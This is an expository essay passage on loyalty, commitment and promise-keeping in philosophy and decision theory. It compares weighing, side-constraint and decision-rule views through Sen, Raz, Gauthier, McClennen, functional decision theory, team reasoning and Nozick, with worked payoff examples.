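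Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that a person believes will leave them worse off than an available alternative. This excludes an accomplice who keeps quiet on principle but also expects his grateful partner to reward him. Sen therefore added a broader definition, which includes choices a person would still have made had they not expected them to be best for their own welfare. Peacock concludes that the reason for a choice makes it a committed one, whether the choice is good or bad for the person who makes it.

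In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the second points out that he has got it. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one, he would have no complaint. He is annoyed because he would have taken it out of politeness, and he expected his friend to be polite as well.

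Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Hausman's weighing view already allows for this, because people can prefer, in his sense, things that do not benefit them. Sen's distinction shows that loyalty need not be a search for pleasant feelings, but it does not show that loyalty is a constraint, since a committed person might still weigh his commitment against other things.

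Sen also proposed a more elaborate structure in which people rank their own preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments*, an online essay, illustrates this with someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but orders the vegetarian dish because they wish they preferred it. Similarly, an accomplice might rank his own freedom first but think it would be better to rank silence first. According to the essay, nobody yet has a good theory of how people combine principles, identities and self-interest into a decision. A constraint is one way to combine them, since the accomplice's principles would limit his options and he would choose among those that remain according to his ordinary preferences.

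### Acting on someone else's goals

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe how Sen later made his claim more radical. In a 1985 paper, he separated three assumptions that economists tend to make together: a person's welfare depends only on what he himself has, his own welfare is his only goal, and all his choices serve his own goals. A mother who grieves over her child's illness is an exception to the first assumption. If she would give up her happiness for the child's, she is also an exception to the second. Sen thought committed people could be exceptions to the third.

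The philosopher Philip Pettit agrees that economists have neglected commitment, but he objects strongly to this last step. In his view, people do what they believe will achieve their goals. Someone else's wishes can lead people to adopt new goals, but they then act on those goals. If the traveller pays because the driver wants her money, getting it to her has become one of his goals, since it is otherwise hard to see why he would pay.

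Hans Bernhard Schmid replies that people can act on goals they hold together. The accomplices may have agreed to stay silent together under questioning. Each then does so as his part in their joint plan, without first making the outcome a private goal. Pettit could answer that each man must at least have the goal of doing his part.

Sen responded to Pettit in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the case of an airline passenger who is enjoying the sun in a window seat. The man beside him asks him to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that his neighbour would do better to read the news, but he lowers the blind. According to Sen, the passenger is following a rule of decent behaviour, which is not to impose his own priorities on other people, rather than adopting his neighbour's goal.

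Pettit could call decent behaviour another of the passenger's goals, and Sen's example doesn't prove otherwise. But the constraint view doesn't need Sen's most radical claim, that people can act on goals other than their own. The accomplice first rules out betrayal, even though it would be one way to achieve his goals, and then chooses the remaining option that serves those goals best. Pettit's objection therefore leaves this two-step procedure intact, but the accomplice still needs a reason to rule out betrayal.

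### Reasons to disregard other reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. One of his examples is Ann, who learns of an investment late in the evening, after an exhausting day, and must decide by midnight. She turns it down without judging its merits, because she is too tired to trust her judgment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her assessment of the investment, though it is no evidence that the investment is bad.

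Raz thought that a promise gives someone a reason to keep it and also an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard some of the reasons against keeping it. The traveller would like to hold on to his $1,000, but having promised to pay, he should not count that wish. Raising the fee to $5,000 would only strengthen a wish he should already be disregarding. An exclusionary reason prevails over the reasons it excludes because of the kind of reason it is, however strong those reasons are.

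Raz's account handles exceptions better than the two-step procedure because it removes reasons rather than options. The traveller's daughter needs an operation costing exactly $1,000. His promise may exclude his wish for money as a reason without excluding her need for surgery. He can then weigh her need against the promise and pay the surgeon, even though no amount of money for himself would have released him from the promise.

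This partly answers Perplexed, who argued that a constraint with exceptions must really be a weight. But someone has to decide what the promise excludes. If it excludes the cost of a holiday but not the cost of an operation, the obvious explanation is that operations matter more. A defender of Raz can say that people settle this when they make the promise, or when a society develops the practice of promising. They may do some weighing then, but the traveller does not have to repeat it in town.

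In *Following the Rules* (2008), the philosopher Joseph Heath tries to fit such norms into decision theory. The theory already includes beliefs about states of the world and desires about outcomes, and Heath adds principles, which apply directly to acts. An accomplice may believe that his partner will stay silent, desire a short sentence, and hold the principle that one doesn't inform on friends. He may have learned this principle from the people who brought him up, as he learned to queue, rather than derived it from a desire for any result of keeping silent.

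On Heath's account, adding constraints to utilities complicates the theory less than Perplexed supposed, because the theory already gives acts a separate place. Heath also argues that people could not speak or reason without following rules, so the ability to follow norms is part of what makes them rational agents. If he is right, there is nothing mysterious about doing something because a rule requires it. That doesn't show that any particular rule is worth following, and an accomplice could be fluent in his language without having any rule against informing. Heath's account also doesn't require people to follow a principle every time it conflicts with a desire.

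### One thought too many

Some philosophers object to weighing on more personal grounds. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A theorist might want him to think that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said that this gives him "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough to motivate him.

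Weighing a loyalty can seem disloyal. Suppose a man learns that his friend spent the night calculating whether to inform on him and narrowly decided against it. The man has lost nothing, but he may reasonably feel that a friend would not have made the calculation. On the constraint view, a loyal friend does not make it because he has already ruled out informing.

Williams's example is also a problem for constraint theorists. The husband's extra thought is about what is permissible, so a man who checks a list of prohibitions before saving his wife also has one thought too many. The argument supports constraints only if people follow them without consulting them, as an accomplice does when it never occurs to him to inform.

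A weighing theorist can reply by separating what makes a choice right from how someone should make it. Peter Railton drew this distinction in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) to defend consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He described two husbands. John looks after his wife because he believes that people should help where they are best placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone else does. She is hurt when he tells her this. Juan looks after his wife because he loves her. If asked how this fits with his wider morality, he can say that the world is better when people have relationships like theirs, but he doesn't have this in mind when he helps her.

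Railton called someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan does not calculate on each occasion, because people who always calculate make poor husbands and friends and so bring about worse results. But he would try to change how he lived if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

If Railton is right, an accomplice could stay silent without deliberating while expected utility remained the standard for judging whether he chose well. This answers Williams if the weighing view is a theory of right choice, but it does not support Perplexed's psychological claim that loyal people weigh their loyalty. Some friends may also mind that Juan's devotion depends indirectly on its being good for the world. That complaint is much weaker than the one against the friend who spent the night doing sums, because Juan's wife need never fear that a bad week will end his devotion.

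### Promises with a price and promises without one

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Prices or Bindings?*, applied the contrast to keeping one's word. His first example is Knut Haukelid, one of four saboteurs who sank a civilian ferry in Norway during the Second World War because it was carrying deuterium for the German nuclear programme, killing eighteen people. Yudkowsky writes that if Haukelid sold his integrity, he got a very high price for it, while other people sell theirs for less than a bagel. One man who left bagels and a cashbox in offices recorded that about 89% of his customers paid and the rest did not.

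Yudkowsky doubts that it is enough to urge people to require higher stakes before they break their word. He defends the philosopher Fichte's remark that he would not break his word even to save humanity. His example is a serial killer who tells a priest that he has killed six people and plans to kill more. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should keep the secret, because the killer would never have confessed to someone who might report him.

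Suppose, for illustration, that a priest who hears such a confession has a 10% chance of talking the killer out of his plans. If priests never tell, they stop one in ten of the killers who confess, but if killers know that priests will tell, none of them confess and priests stop nobody. Yet once a killer has confessed, the priest could probably stop him by calling the police. A priest who weighs only the consequences of that call will make it, and a killer who can foresee this won't confess.

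Yudkowsky says the same reasoning applies however high the stakes are. If people can guess that someone would lie to save the world, they will not believe him when the world is in danger. Yudkowsky's claim is that people who would keep their promises whatever was at stake can obtain trust that others can't, not that one person's honour is worth more than everyone's lives. The philosopher David Gauthier makes a similar case for agents who limit their pursuit of gain so that others will cooperate with them.

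The argument depends on people being able to tell who will keep their word without exception. Catholic priests belong to a church that would condemn any of them for breaking the seal of confession, but most people who make promises have no such institution backing their word. A reputation for putting humanity first could be useful too, since almost everyone might prefer to deal with such a person.

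Yudkowsky had not condemned Haukelid for sinking the ship, and a reader of *Prices or Bindings?* asked what Haukelid should have done if he had needed to promise not to harm it to get aboard. Under an absolute rule about promises, he would have had to break his word or let the cargo sail. In a later discussion, *Seq Rerun Prices or Bindings*, another reader accepted that someone who makes a stupid promise may have to choose between acting stupidly and acting dishonourably. This reader thought that adding "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid" to every promise would make oaths too weak.

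### Loyalties that conflict

Suppose the police tell an accomplice that they will charge his innocent brother unless he names his partner. If he has constraints against betraying a partner and abandoning a brother, the first step rules out both of his options and leaves none for the second. If he weighed the two loyalties instead, he might find the choice agonising, but he would still have both options.

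A constraint theorist could allow only prohibitions on what the agent himself does, like Nozick's. The accomplice breaks none of these by keeping quiet, so he stays silent and his brother goes to prison, however long the sentence. Many people would think he should put his brother before his partner. Restricting the constraints this way also doesn't remove every conflict, because he may have promised his partner that he would keep silent and his mother that he would protect his brother.

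A man whose constraints protect both his brother and his partner could rank those constraints, with his brother first. But if the ranking is strict, he must betray his partner, who would get a ten-year sentence, to save his brother from a small fine.

It seems more sensible for the accomplice to weigh the two loyalties when they conflict and still ignore any reward for himself. Raz allows for this, since he thinks exclusionary reasons can conflict and vary in strength. But weighing loyalties may bring back the common scale that the constraint was supposed to avoid. Suppose the accomplice would name his partner to spare his brother five years in prison, and would let his brother serve those five years in exchange for a large enough fortune. It is then hard to explain why no fortune could persuade him to name his partner. To avoid this problem, he must also refuse to trade his brother's freedom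 for money.

### Catastrophic stakes

Suppose the partner has hidden a bomb, and many people will die unless the accomplice talks. If the constraint on him is absolute, he still says nothing. In a footnote, Nozick said he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on his book, argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Even if the separateness of persons gives people some protection from being used for others' benefit, it doesn't follow that the protection is unlimited.

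The usual reply is to give the constraint a threshold. The accomplice might remove betrayal from his options as long as fewer than 1,000 lives depend on it, and restore it when the number is higher. This can lead to different choices from giving loyalty a finite weight equal to 1,000 lives. Suppose 900 lives are at stake and the police add a reward. Someone who weighs loyalty against other considerations would betray his partner if the reward were large enough, but an accomplice whose threshold counts only lives would still refuse, as he refused a payoff of 500.

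A fixed threshold creates two problems. At 999 lives, the accomplice lets everyone die as though their lives did not matter against his silence, and at 1,000 he talks. Someone who weighs the considerations also has a tipping point, but the two sides are about equal there, so it matters little which way he goes. A constraint theorist has to explain why one more life should suddenly make the other 999 count. The threshold also has the perverse result that someone who wants the accomplice to talk can put one more person in danger to reach it.

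If Yudkowsky is right about trust, being willing to break a confidence has another drawback. A man planning to kill more than 1,000 people can guess that his partner would reveal the plan, so he will not share it, and the partner never gets the chance to dissuade him.

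## The case for building loyalty into the decision rule

A purely self-interested traveller could get his ride by ruling out cheating, but the constraint view gives him no selfish reason to keep ruling it out once he is in town. Defenders of the decision-rule view try to supply such a reason without giving him new values. They argue that even a selfish agent does badly by evaluating options in the usual way, which is only by what each would bring about from now on.

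### Constrained maximization

The philosopher David Gauthier worked out the best-known version of this argument. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he contrasts choices in a fixed environment with strategic choices, in which people respond to what they expect one another to do. A shopper facing fixed prices does well by getting as much of what she values as she can, but Gauthier thinks this principle fails people in strategic situations. He objects to maximizing rather than to selfishness, since an "egoist" in his sense may value things other than his own happiness, as long as his values don't simply depend on other people's.

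The accomplices' situation is the kind of case he discusses. Mutual betrayal is the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which each man has made his best reply to the other. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual betrayal is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal, because another outcome gives both men 3 instead of 1. Men who always make their best reply therefore end up with the only outcome that both would trade for another.

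Gauthier says this shows that egoists do badly as a group, but does not yet refute egoism, because each egoist wants to know whether egoism is bad for him. In 1967, Gauthier thought nobody could give the egoist a self-interested reason to change, because it seemed paradoxical that advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage. By 1983 he thought he had been wrong.

Gauthier's full answer, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever he expects to be best for himself. A constrained maximizer does his part in a fair cooperative plan if he expects the others to do theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them. If he expects them to cheat, he acts as a straightforward maximizer would.

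The constrained maximizer still gives up something each time he cooperates. McClennen (1988) explains in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that the constrained maximizer benefits because people let him into arrangements from which they would exclude a straightforward maximizer. McClennen also distinguishes constrained maximization from concern for reputation. Both types may cooperate in a repeated game for the sake of later rounds, but in the last round only the constrained maximizer cooperates, provided he expects his partner to be a constrained maximizer too.

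### Why the disposition has to show

If nobody could tell the two types apart, a straightforward maximizer would receive the same offers as everyone else and gain more from them by cheating. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if people are at least "translucent", meaning others can detect their dispositions fairly reliably, though not perfectly.

The accomplices' payoffs show how reliably. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, suppose they recognise each other with probability h and both keep silent, and otherwise both betray. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, suppose he is fooled with probability e, keeps silent and gets 0. Otherwise both betray. The average payoffs are then:

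- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rh − (1 − r)e
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4re

The constrained maximizer does better than the straightforward maximizer when h/e is greater than (1 + 3r)/2r. If h is 0.8, e is 0.2 and half the population is constrained, the constrained maximizer averages 1.7 and the straightforward maximizer 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.98 and 1.08. With these detection rates, the constrained maximizer does better only when more than a fifth of the population is constrained.

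The economist Robert Sugden notes in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that Gauthier did not prove constrained maximization better in all conditions. A lone honest person among crooks, or anyone living among accomplished liars, has no selfish reason to adopt it. A person who could learn to look trustworthy without being so would do better than someone who really was trustworthy.

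### At the cash machine

Suppose the traveller is a constrained maximizer, and the driver has seen this in his face and taken him to town. The disposition has already got him the ride, and he would save the fare by dropping it now. MacIntosh (1989) argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier cannot explain why paying is then both free and rational.

MacIntosh considers two forms the disposition could take. It might be a permanent psychological mechanism, such as a compulsion implanted by a hypnotist, that makes the traveller pay regardless of what he prefers at the time. He had good reason to want the mechanism, but in MacIntosh's view he has only arranged to behave irrationally later. Alternatively, the traveller might have acquired a new preference for cooperating with people like himself, strong enough to outweigh his preference for keeping the money. He then pays freely and rationally, but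 he is still maximizing without constraint, only with different preferences.

MacIntosh thinks the second interpretation fits Gauthier's argument better. On that interpretation, Gauthier would be a weighing theorist who explains why selfish people should want to become less selfish. To remain a separate position, the decision-rule view has to explain why paying is rational in town even though the traveller's values haven't changed.

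Gauthier later took a more radical position. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), he argues that the standard for rational interaction is optimality rather than maximization, so people should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome instead of looking for their best reply to one another. According to a review of his collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, he came to think that a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace the orthodox one. On this theory, a traveller who pays meets every standard he ought to accept. But Gauthier had set out to persuade egoists by their own standard, and an egoist can ask why he should care whether outcomes are optimal for everybody.

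### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen traced loyalty to an agent's relation to his own plans. He contrasted three ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser does what looks best at each moment, without considering how his preferences will change. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later and plans around it, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it.

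In the desert, a sophisticated traveller foresees that once he reaches town he will keep his money rather than pay the driver. He looks for a way to commit himself to paying, perhaps by giving her his watch as security, and if he has nothing to give her he stays in the desert. The resolute traveller needs no security. He sees that his best available plan is to ride to town and pay, since the driver would detect any plan to ride without paying, and he follows that plan once he is in town.

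McClennen denies that this traveller acts against his preferences. Given the plan, the traveller prefers paying to walking away, but if someone offered him the same two bank balances without that history, he would take the larger. McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call such an agent constrained, because the agent maximizes his preferences among actions, though not his preferences among outcomes considered separately from the plan.

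This reply avoids MacIntosh's first interpretation, since no mechanism overrides the traveller's will. It comes close to the second, but the traveller has not become fond of honesty or of drivers in general. He prefers to pay because of his plan, and would have had a different preference if a different plan had been best. Most theorists consider it irrational for preferences to shift with context in this way. McClennen answers that such preferences are sometimes useful, and hence rational. A critic can accept that being someone who keeps to his plans was useful to the traveller in the desert, and still ask how it is useful to him once he is in town.

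### Links that are not causes

SilasBarta tried to answer that question in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* by denying that a good choice must cause some future benefit. He drew on *Good and Real* (2006), in which the computer scientist Gary Drescher argues that an act can be a means to an end without causing it, if the end depends on the act in some other way. SilasBarta thinks people should count these acausal links "on par with" causal ones.

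Drescher illustrates this with a choice of ice cream. Someone choosing a flavour for himself needs to consider only what his choice will cause. Suppose instead that eating his favourite would shorten another person's life. An ideal agent will notice that if he puts his own pleasure first, others in the same position will probably do the same, and probably already have, for the same reason. Their choices can harm him too. Drescher argues that people tend to call actions ethical when they reflect these non-causal links between people's choices, and selfish when they reflect only causal links.

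He compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave a smaller sum in an open box untouched. Many people feel drawn to take only the closed box, although their choice can't change what is in it. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* quotes a passage in which Drescher says that altruistic inclinations have the same source. In his view, people respond to a link between act and goal without recognising the link, and experience it instead as a sense that others deserve good treatment.

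SilasBarta uses this idea to reinterpret experiments that the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene had reviewed. Researchers gave people moral dilemmas with the usual harmful consequences removed. People stuck to their verdicts anyway and said that they just knew the act was wrong. Greene took this as a sign of poor reasoning. SilasBarta replies that people who act on an acausal benefit would also be unable to name a future benefit. He is right that failing to name one doesn't prove them irrational, but people defending a mere prejudice would also fail to name one, so the experiments support neither reading over the other.

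SilasBarta then compares two explanations of why a survivor pays Omega its cent. Either the survivor values Omega's getting the money, or he values only his own benefit but is limited to decision rules that could have got him rescued. SilasBarta says both explanations fit the survivor's behavior, and he prefers the second because it assumes one fewer value. He explains the accomplices' silence in the same way, and also parents' care for their children, with natural selection in Omega's place.

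### The two cases in numbers

Suppose the traveller's life is worth 1,000,000 to him, death is worth 0, and the fare is 100. The driver predicts correctly with probability p, whether he is a payer or not. The average results of the two policies are:

- paying: p × (1,000,000 − 100) = 999,900p
- not paying: (1 − p) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when 1,999,900p is greater than 1,000,000, which means p must be above about 0.500025. The driver therefore needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, payers average 509,949 and non-payers 490,000. The threshold is this low because the fare is very small compared with the value of a life. If the fare were 500,000, she would need to be right more than two thirds of the time.

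For the accomplices, the conditional expectations are the evidential theorist's, so silence is ahead when the chance of a matching choice is above 5/7.

Both sides accept the arithmetic, and even a causal decision theorist stranded in the desert would gladly take a pill that made him pay later. They disagree about whether the arithmetic should still affect the traveller's choice once he is in town and knows he has survived.

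### Timeless and functional decision theory

In 2010, Yudkowsky tried to turn the idea into a definite rule, which he called timeless decision theory. He proposed that an agent should choose as if settling the result of a calculation that may also occur elsewhere, for instance in the mind of someone predicting the agent. Two identical calculators in different cities, for example, will show the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other.

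In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed from it, the agent treats his choice as the output of a mathematical function. He asks which output would have the best results, counting every place where that output makes a difference. In the desert, the driver predicted what he would do in town. If the output had been "keep the money", she would have driven on, so he pays for wholly selfish reasons.

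The evidential traveller keeps his money because he takes his rescue as given. The functional traveller doesn't take it as given when he compares paying with keeping the money, because he evaluates paying as part of a policy that the driver assessed before she decided whether to stop.

Functional decision theory also ignores correlations that don't run through the agent's reasoning. Suppose there is a 3/7 chance that an accomplice's partner reasons exactly as he does, and that the partner otherwise tosses a coin. Their choices then match 5/7 of the time, and silence and betrayal have equal expected value under both evidential and functional decision theory. Now suppose their choices match just as often, but only because the two men picked up the same habits in the same gang. The accomplice's choice is still equally good evidence of his partner's, so an evidential theorist still values the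 two options equally. A functional theorist betrays, because his partner's choice doesn't depend on his own reasoning.

### The causal theorist's objections

Causal decision theorists reject these calculations because the calculations treat the choice in town as though it could still affect the rescue, which is already settled. Payers do better on average, but causal theorists say this is because the driver has chosen to reward a disposition to act irrationally. Similarly, if a millionaire paid people to believe that the earth is flat, the believers would be richer, but their belief would still be false.

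Defenders of functional decision theory reply that the driver gives a ride to any traveller who will pay, however he reasons, whereas the millionaire rewards a belief for its own sake. Causal theorists answer that this doesn't help someone who is already in town.

Another difficulty is that if the functional agent's decision function in fact returns "pay", he can evaluate keeping the money only by supposing that the same function returns "keep the money". This is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 54 and asking what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for answering such questions.

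It is also unclear how much of ordinary life the theory covers. A driver who reads faces doesn't carry out the traveller's reasoning. She sees him blush, and his character may cause both the blush and the later cheating. The functional theorist can link her prediction to his decision if his face responds to what he would decide on reflection, but not if it only reveals that he is a nervous man from a dishonest family.

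### Asking what we should do

Other theorists keep the payoffs the same but change the question an agent asks. In team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed from an idea of David Hodgson's, each player asks "What should we do?" and then does his part.

Sugden illustrates the need to build loyalty into the decision rule with an example of two footballers. One must pass the ball left or right, and the other must run to meet it, with no time to communicate. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Right seems the obvious choice, but when the coach says so, the first player objects that right is best for him only if his teammate also goes right, and the teammate is in the same position. Left is each player's best reply if the other goes left, so both going left is an equilibrium, as is both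 going right. By the usual reasoning, a player should go right only if he thinks there is more than a 10/21 chance that his teammate will too.

Greater concern for each other wouldn't help the footballers. They already want the same thing, and if each added the other's payoff to his own, the payoffs would double and the problem would stay the same. This is good evidence that some cooperation depends on how people reason and can't be produced by adding terms to their utility functions. It doesn't show that the accomplices' loyalty works the same way, because each accomplice gains by betraying a silent partner, while neither footballer gains by leaving his teammate stranded.

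Two accomplices who reason as a team compare the four outcomes in the table by how good they are for the pair. If they go by total gain, mutual silence gets them 6, one betrayal 5 and two betrayals 2, so each keeps silent as his part of the best plan. Some game theorists would object that a man who keeps silent can't have had the payoffs in the table. Sugden avoids this by taking payoffs to record what each player would choose if he had nobody else's choice to consider. Payoffs defined this way don't settle what he does in a game, so he can keep silent without contradicting them.

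The traveller's case shows that the choice of team objective matters. Once the traveller is in town, paying the driver only moves money from one team member to the other, so a team that cares about its combined payoff has no reason to require it. Gauthier's constrained maximizer considers what the two would have agreed to. The driver would not have agreed to drive for nothing, so the traveller pays. Sugden regards constrained maximization as a distinctive kind of team reasoning, based on a hypothetical bargain rather than a common goal, and finds it attractive.

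In *How We Cooperate* (2019), the economist John Roemer describes a "Kantian" optimizer, who asks which action he would most like everyone to take. The accomplices then compare only two outcomes, 3 each if both keep silent and 1 each if neither does, so both keep silent. Roemer contrasts this approach with adding altruism or a sense of fairness to people's preferences. His agents may be entirely selfish and need not believe that their choice influences anyone, but they must trust that others are choosing in the same way.

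Roemer's rule does not always recommend loyalty. Suppose betraying a silent partner were worth 7 instead of 5, and the men could choose at random. If both kept silent with probability x, each would average 1 + 5x − 3x², which is highest when x is 5/6, so under the rule each would betray the other one time in six. The rule also applies only to people in similar positions. The traveller and the driver have different things to offer, so there is no single action that the traveller could want both of them to take.

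### Fewer values, but which rule?

These theories give some support to SilasBarta's claim about simplicity, since each is a way for selfish people to act loyally. But he explains only that the survivor uses some rule that could have got him rescued. A reader of his essay complained that he had never specified a rule. SilasBarta replied that he meant rules that give non-zero weight to acausal links. The reader answered that this was nearly true by definition, and that "non-zero" covered many different weights.

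Paying the driver and staying silent require very different weights. Suppose an agent averages two evaluations of each option, a causal one and one that includes acausal links, and gives the second a share w. If the driver predicts perfectly and the fare is 100, paying is 100 worse on the causal evaluation and 999,900 better on the other, so the agent pays if w is above 1/10,000. If accomplices are certain to match, silence is 2 better on the acausal evaluation. It is 1.5 worse on the causal one if each man, setting the link aside, thinks his partner equally likely to talk or keep quiet. He therefore keeps silent only if w is above 3/7. An agent with w between these two values would pay for his rescue from the desert but betray his accomplice. SilasBarta's view that both kinds of link count equally would cover both cases, but the rescue is no evidence for a weight that high.

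SilasBarta also said that it didn't matter why the traveller paid. He might feel honour-bound or grateful, or believe that he would go to hell if he refused. In each case he behaves as if he recognised the link between paying and being rescued. This makes the theory broad but weakens its claim to be simpler. A traveller who weighs his honour in the ordinary way, as Perplexed's "honor module" would lead him to, also chooses in a way that gets him rescued. To conclude that the survivor is selfish and pays anyway, SilasBarta needs an assumption of his own, that the decision rule counts acausal links.

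When Perplexed pressed him for details, SilasBarta named timeless decision theory as the rule he had in mind. He said that an agent following it keeps the same values but changes the probabilities it uses to evaluate its acts. A fair comparison is therefore between adding one value and adopting a new, unfinished account of how to evaluate options, and most readers will find the extra value easier to understand.

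A single decision rule that counts acausal links could handle the driver, a silent Omega and the accomplices, whereas a theorist who treats loyalty as a consideration to weigh may need a different value for each case. This is an advantage only if people really would pay a silent Omega.

Another reader proposed a test to distinguish the two views. It adds a second predictor, who never gave the traveller a ride. A traveller who pays only because of the link will give this predictor nothing, while one who values the welfare of predictors may well give it something. The reader applied the test to parents who make sacrifices for their children although their own parents made none for them, and thought that such parents must simply value their children. SilasBarta agreed that the first animal to care for its young could not have been responding to a link, but maintained that its descendants behave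 as if they were, because they would not exist if their ancestors had behaved differently.

People do help those who have never helped them and never will. The ice cream argument might apply to some of these cases, since a person who helps strangers may belong to a population whose members help him. It can't apply to someone who knows he will never need such help and who learns nothing from his choice about how anyone has treated him.

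Some loyal friends pose a similar problem. Suppose an accomplice's partner is a simple man who would keep silent whatever anyone else did. Because his silence doesn't depend on the accomplice's reasoning, a selfish accomplice who follows functional decision theory will betray him and take the 5. Gauthier's constrained maximizer will keep silent if he regards his friend as doing his part in a joint plan. The two rules lead to the same choice with partners who are alike, but not with this friend, whom most people would think it especially shameful to betray.

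## Nozick's later proposal: several scores for each act, weighed together

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would all advise a selfish accomplice to betray a partner who will keep silent whatever happens. Robert Nozick, who had defended side constraints in the 1970s, later proposed a rule under which the accomplice might keep silent because of what silence would symbolize.

He set out the rule in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), a pair of lectures that he revised for his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). An agent gives each act A three scores, multiplies each score by a weight, and chooses the act with the highest total. Nozick called this total the act's decision-value:

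DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

CEU is the act's expected utility as a causal theorist would calculate it, and EEU is its expected utility as an evidential theorist would calculate it. SU is its symbolic utility, the value it gets from what it stands for. The three Ws are weights on whole ways of evaluating an act, whereas Perplexed's weights applied to considerations such as honour.

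### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's case for using more than one score comes from Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that Drescher compared with his ice cream case. The physicist William Newcomb invented it, and Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces an open box and a closed box, and takes either both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor predicted that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

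Suppose she is right 99% of the time. By evidential reasoning, the closed box alone is worth $990,000 on average and both boxes together are worth $11,000, so the player should take only the closed box. By causal reasoning, the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, so the player gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes in either case.

In 1969 Nozick favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, retell one of his examples. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of a hereditary disease, or Tom, who didn't have it. The disease is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic but considers athletics, because choosing it would be evidence that he isn't Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does can change who his father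 was.

By 1991 Nozick had noticed that few people apply either argument consistently when the amount in the first box changes. People who take both boxes in the original problem become reluctant when the first box holds only $1, though by causal reasoning they should take both even for a cent. People who leave the $1,000 become reluctant to leave $900,000, though by evidential reasoning they should leave anything below $980,000 if the value of money is proportional to its amount.

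Nozick concluded that nobody has complete confidence in either argument. He then made the stronger claim that both arguments give legitimate reasons, and that the weights measure the force of each. If the first box holds X dollars, taking both is X better on the causal score and 980,000 − X worse on the evidential score. A player who weights the two scores equally therefore leaves the first box if it holds less than $490,000.

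Nozick reported no experiment, but the shifts he described are easy to recognise. Small doubts about the set-up could explain both shifts without appealing to two principles. Schmidtz and Wright suggest that people doubt the assurance that their choice can't affect the closed box. For example, the predictor might also work as a stage magician, and someone might be moving around under the stage. A causal theorist who sees one chance in 2,000 that leaving the first box will get her the $1 million values that chance at $500, so she takes the first box if it holds $1,000 but leaves it if it holds $1. An evidential theorist who suspects that the predictor is right only 94% of the time should take both boxes once the first holds more than $880,000.

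### What an act stands for

Nozick introduced symbolic utility through Freud's account of neurotic habits. A man who washes his hands all day gains little from the cleanliness, but washing stands for being free of guilt, so he gives it some of the value of actually being free of guilt. Nozick also mentioned people who risked death in duels to maintain their honour. He thought one mark of a symbolic act was that people keep doing it despite strong evidence that it doesn't have its supposed effect.

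Principles can give an act this kind of meaning. If someone resolves never to eat between meals, today's snack stands for all the later ones, so she compares its pleasure with the harm of a lifetime of snacking. Similarly, if an accomplice has resolved never to inform, one betrayal can stand for a lifetime of betrayals.

His silence may also symbolize being a loyal friend. If he values being one, keeping silent tonight takes on some of that value, even if it would do little to make him one. But Nozick accepted that talking could also have symbolic value, for someone who sees it as "being rational, not being swayed by sentimentality".

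Nozick thought of symbolic utility as ordinary utility that an act has because it stands for something the agent values. An act can also cause something the agent values or be evidence of it, and his formula has a term for each of these three connections.

### The accomplices' scores

For the causal score, suppose the accomplice thinks his partner is equally likely to talk or keep silent. For the evidential score, he sees, as before, a 90% chance that their choices will match. The table shows the results when both weights are 1, before he considers what either act stands for.

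| | Causal score | Evidential score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| **Betray** | 3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Betrayal scores 0.2 higher than silence. If betrayal has no symbolic value for him, he will stay silent as long as the weighted symbolic value of loyalty is above 0.2.

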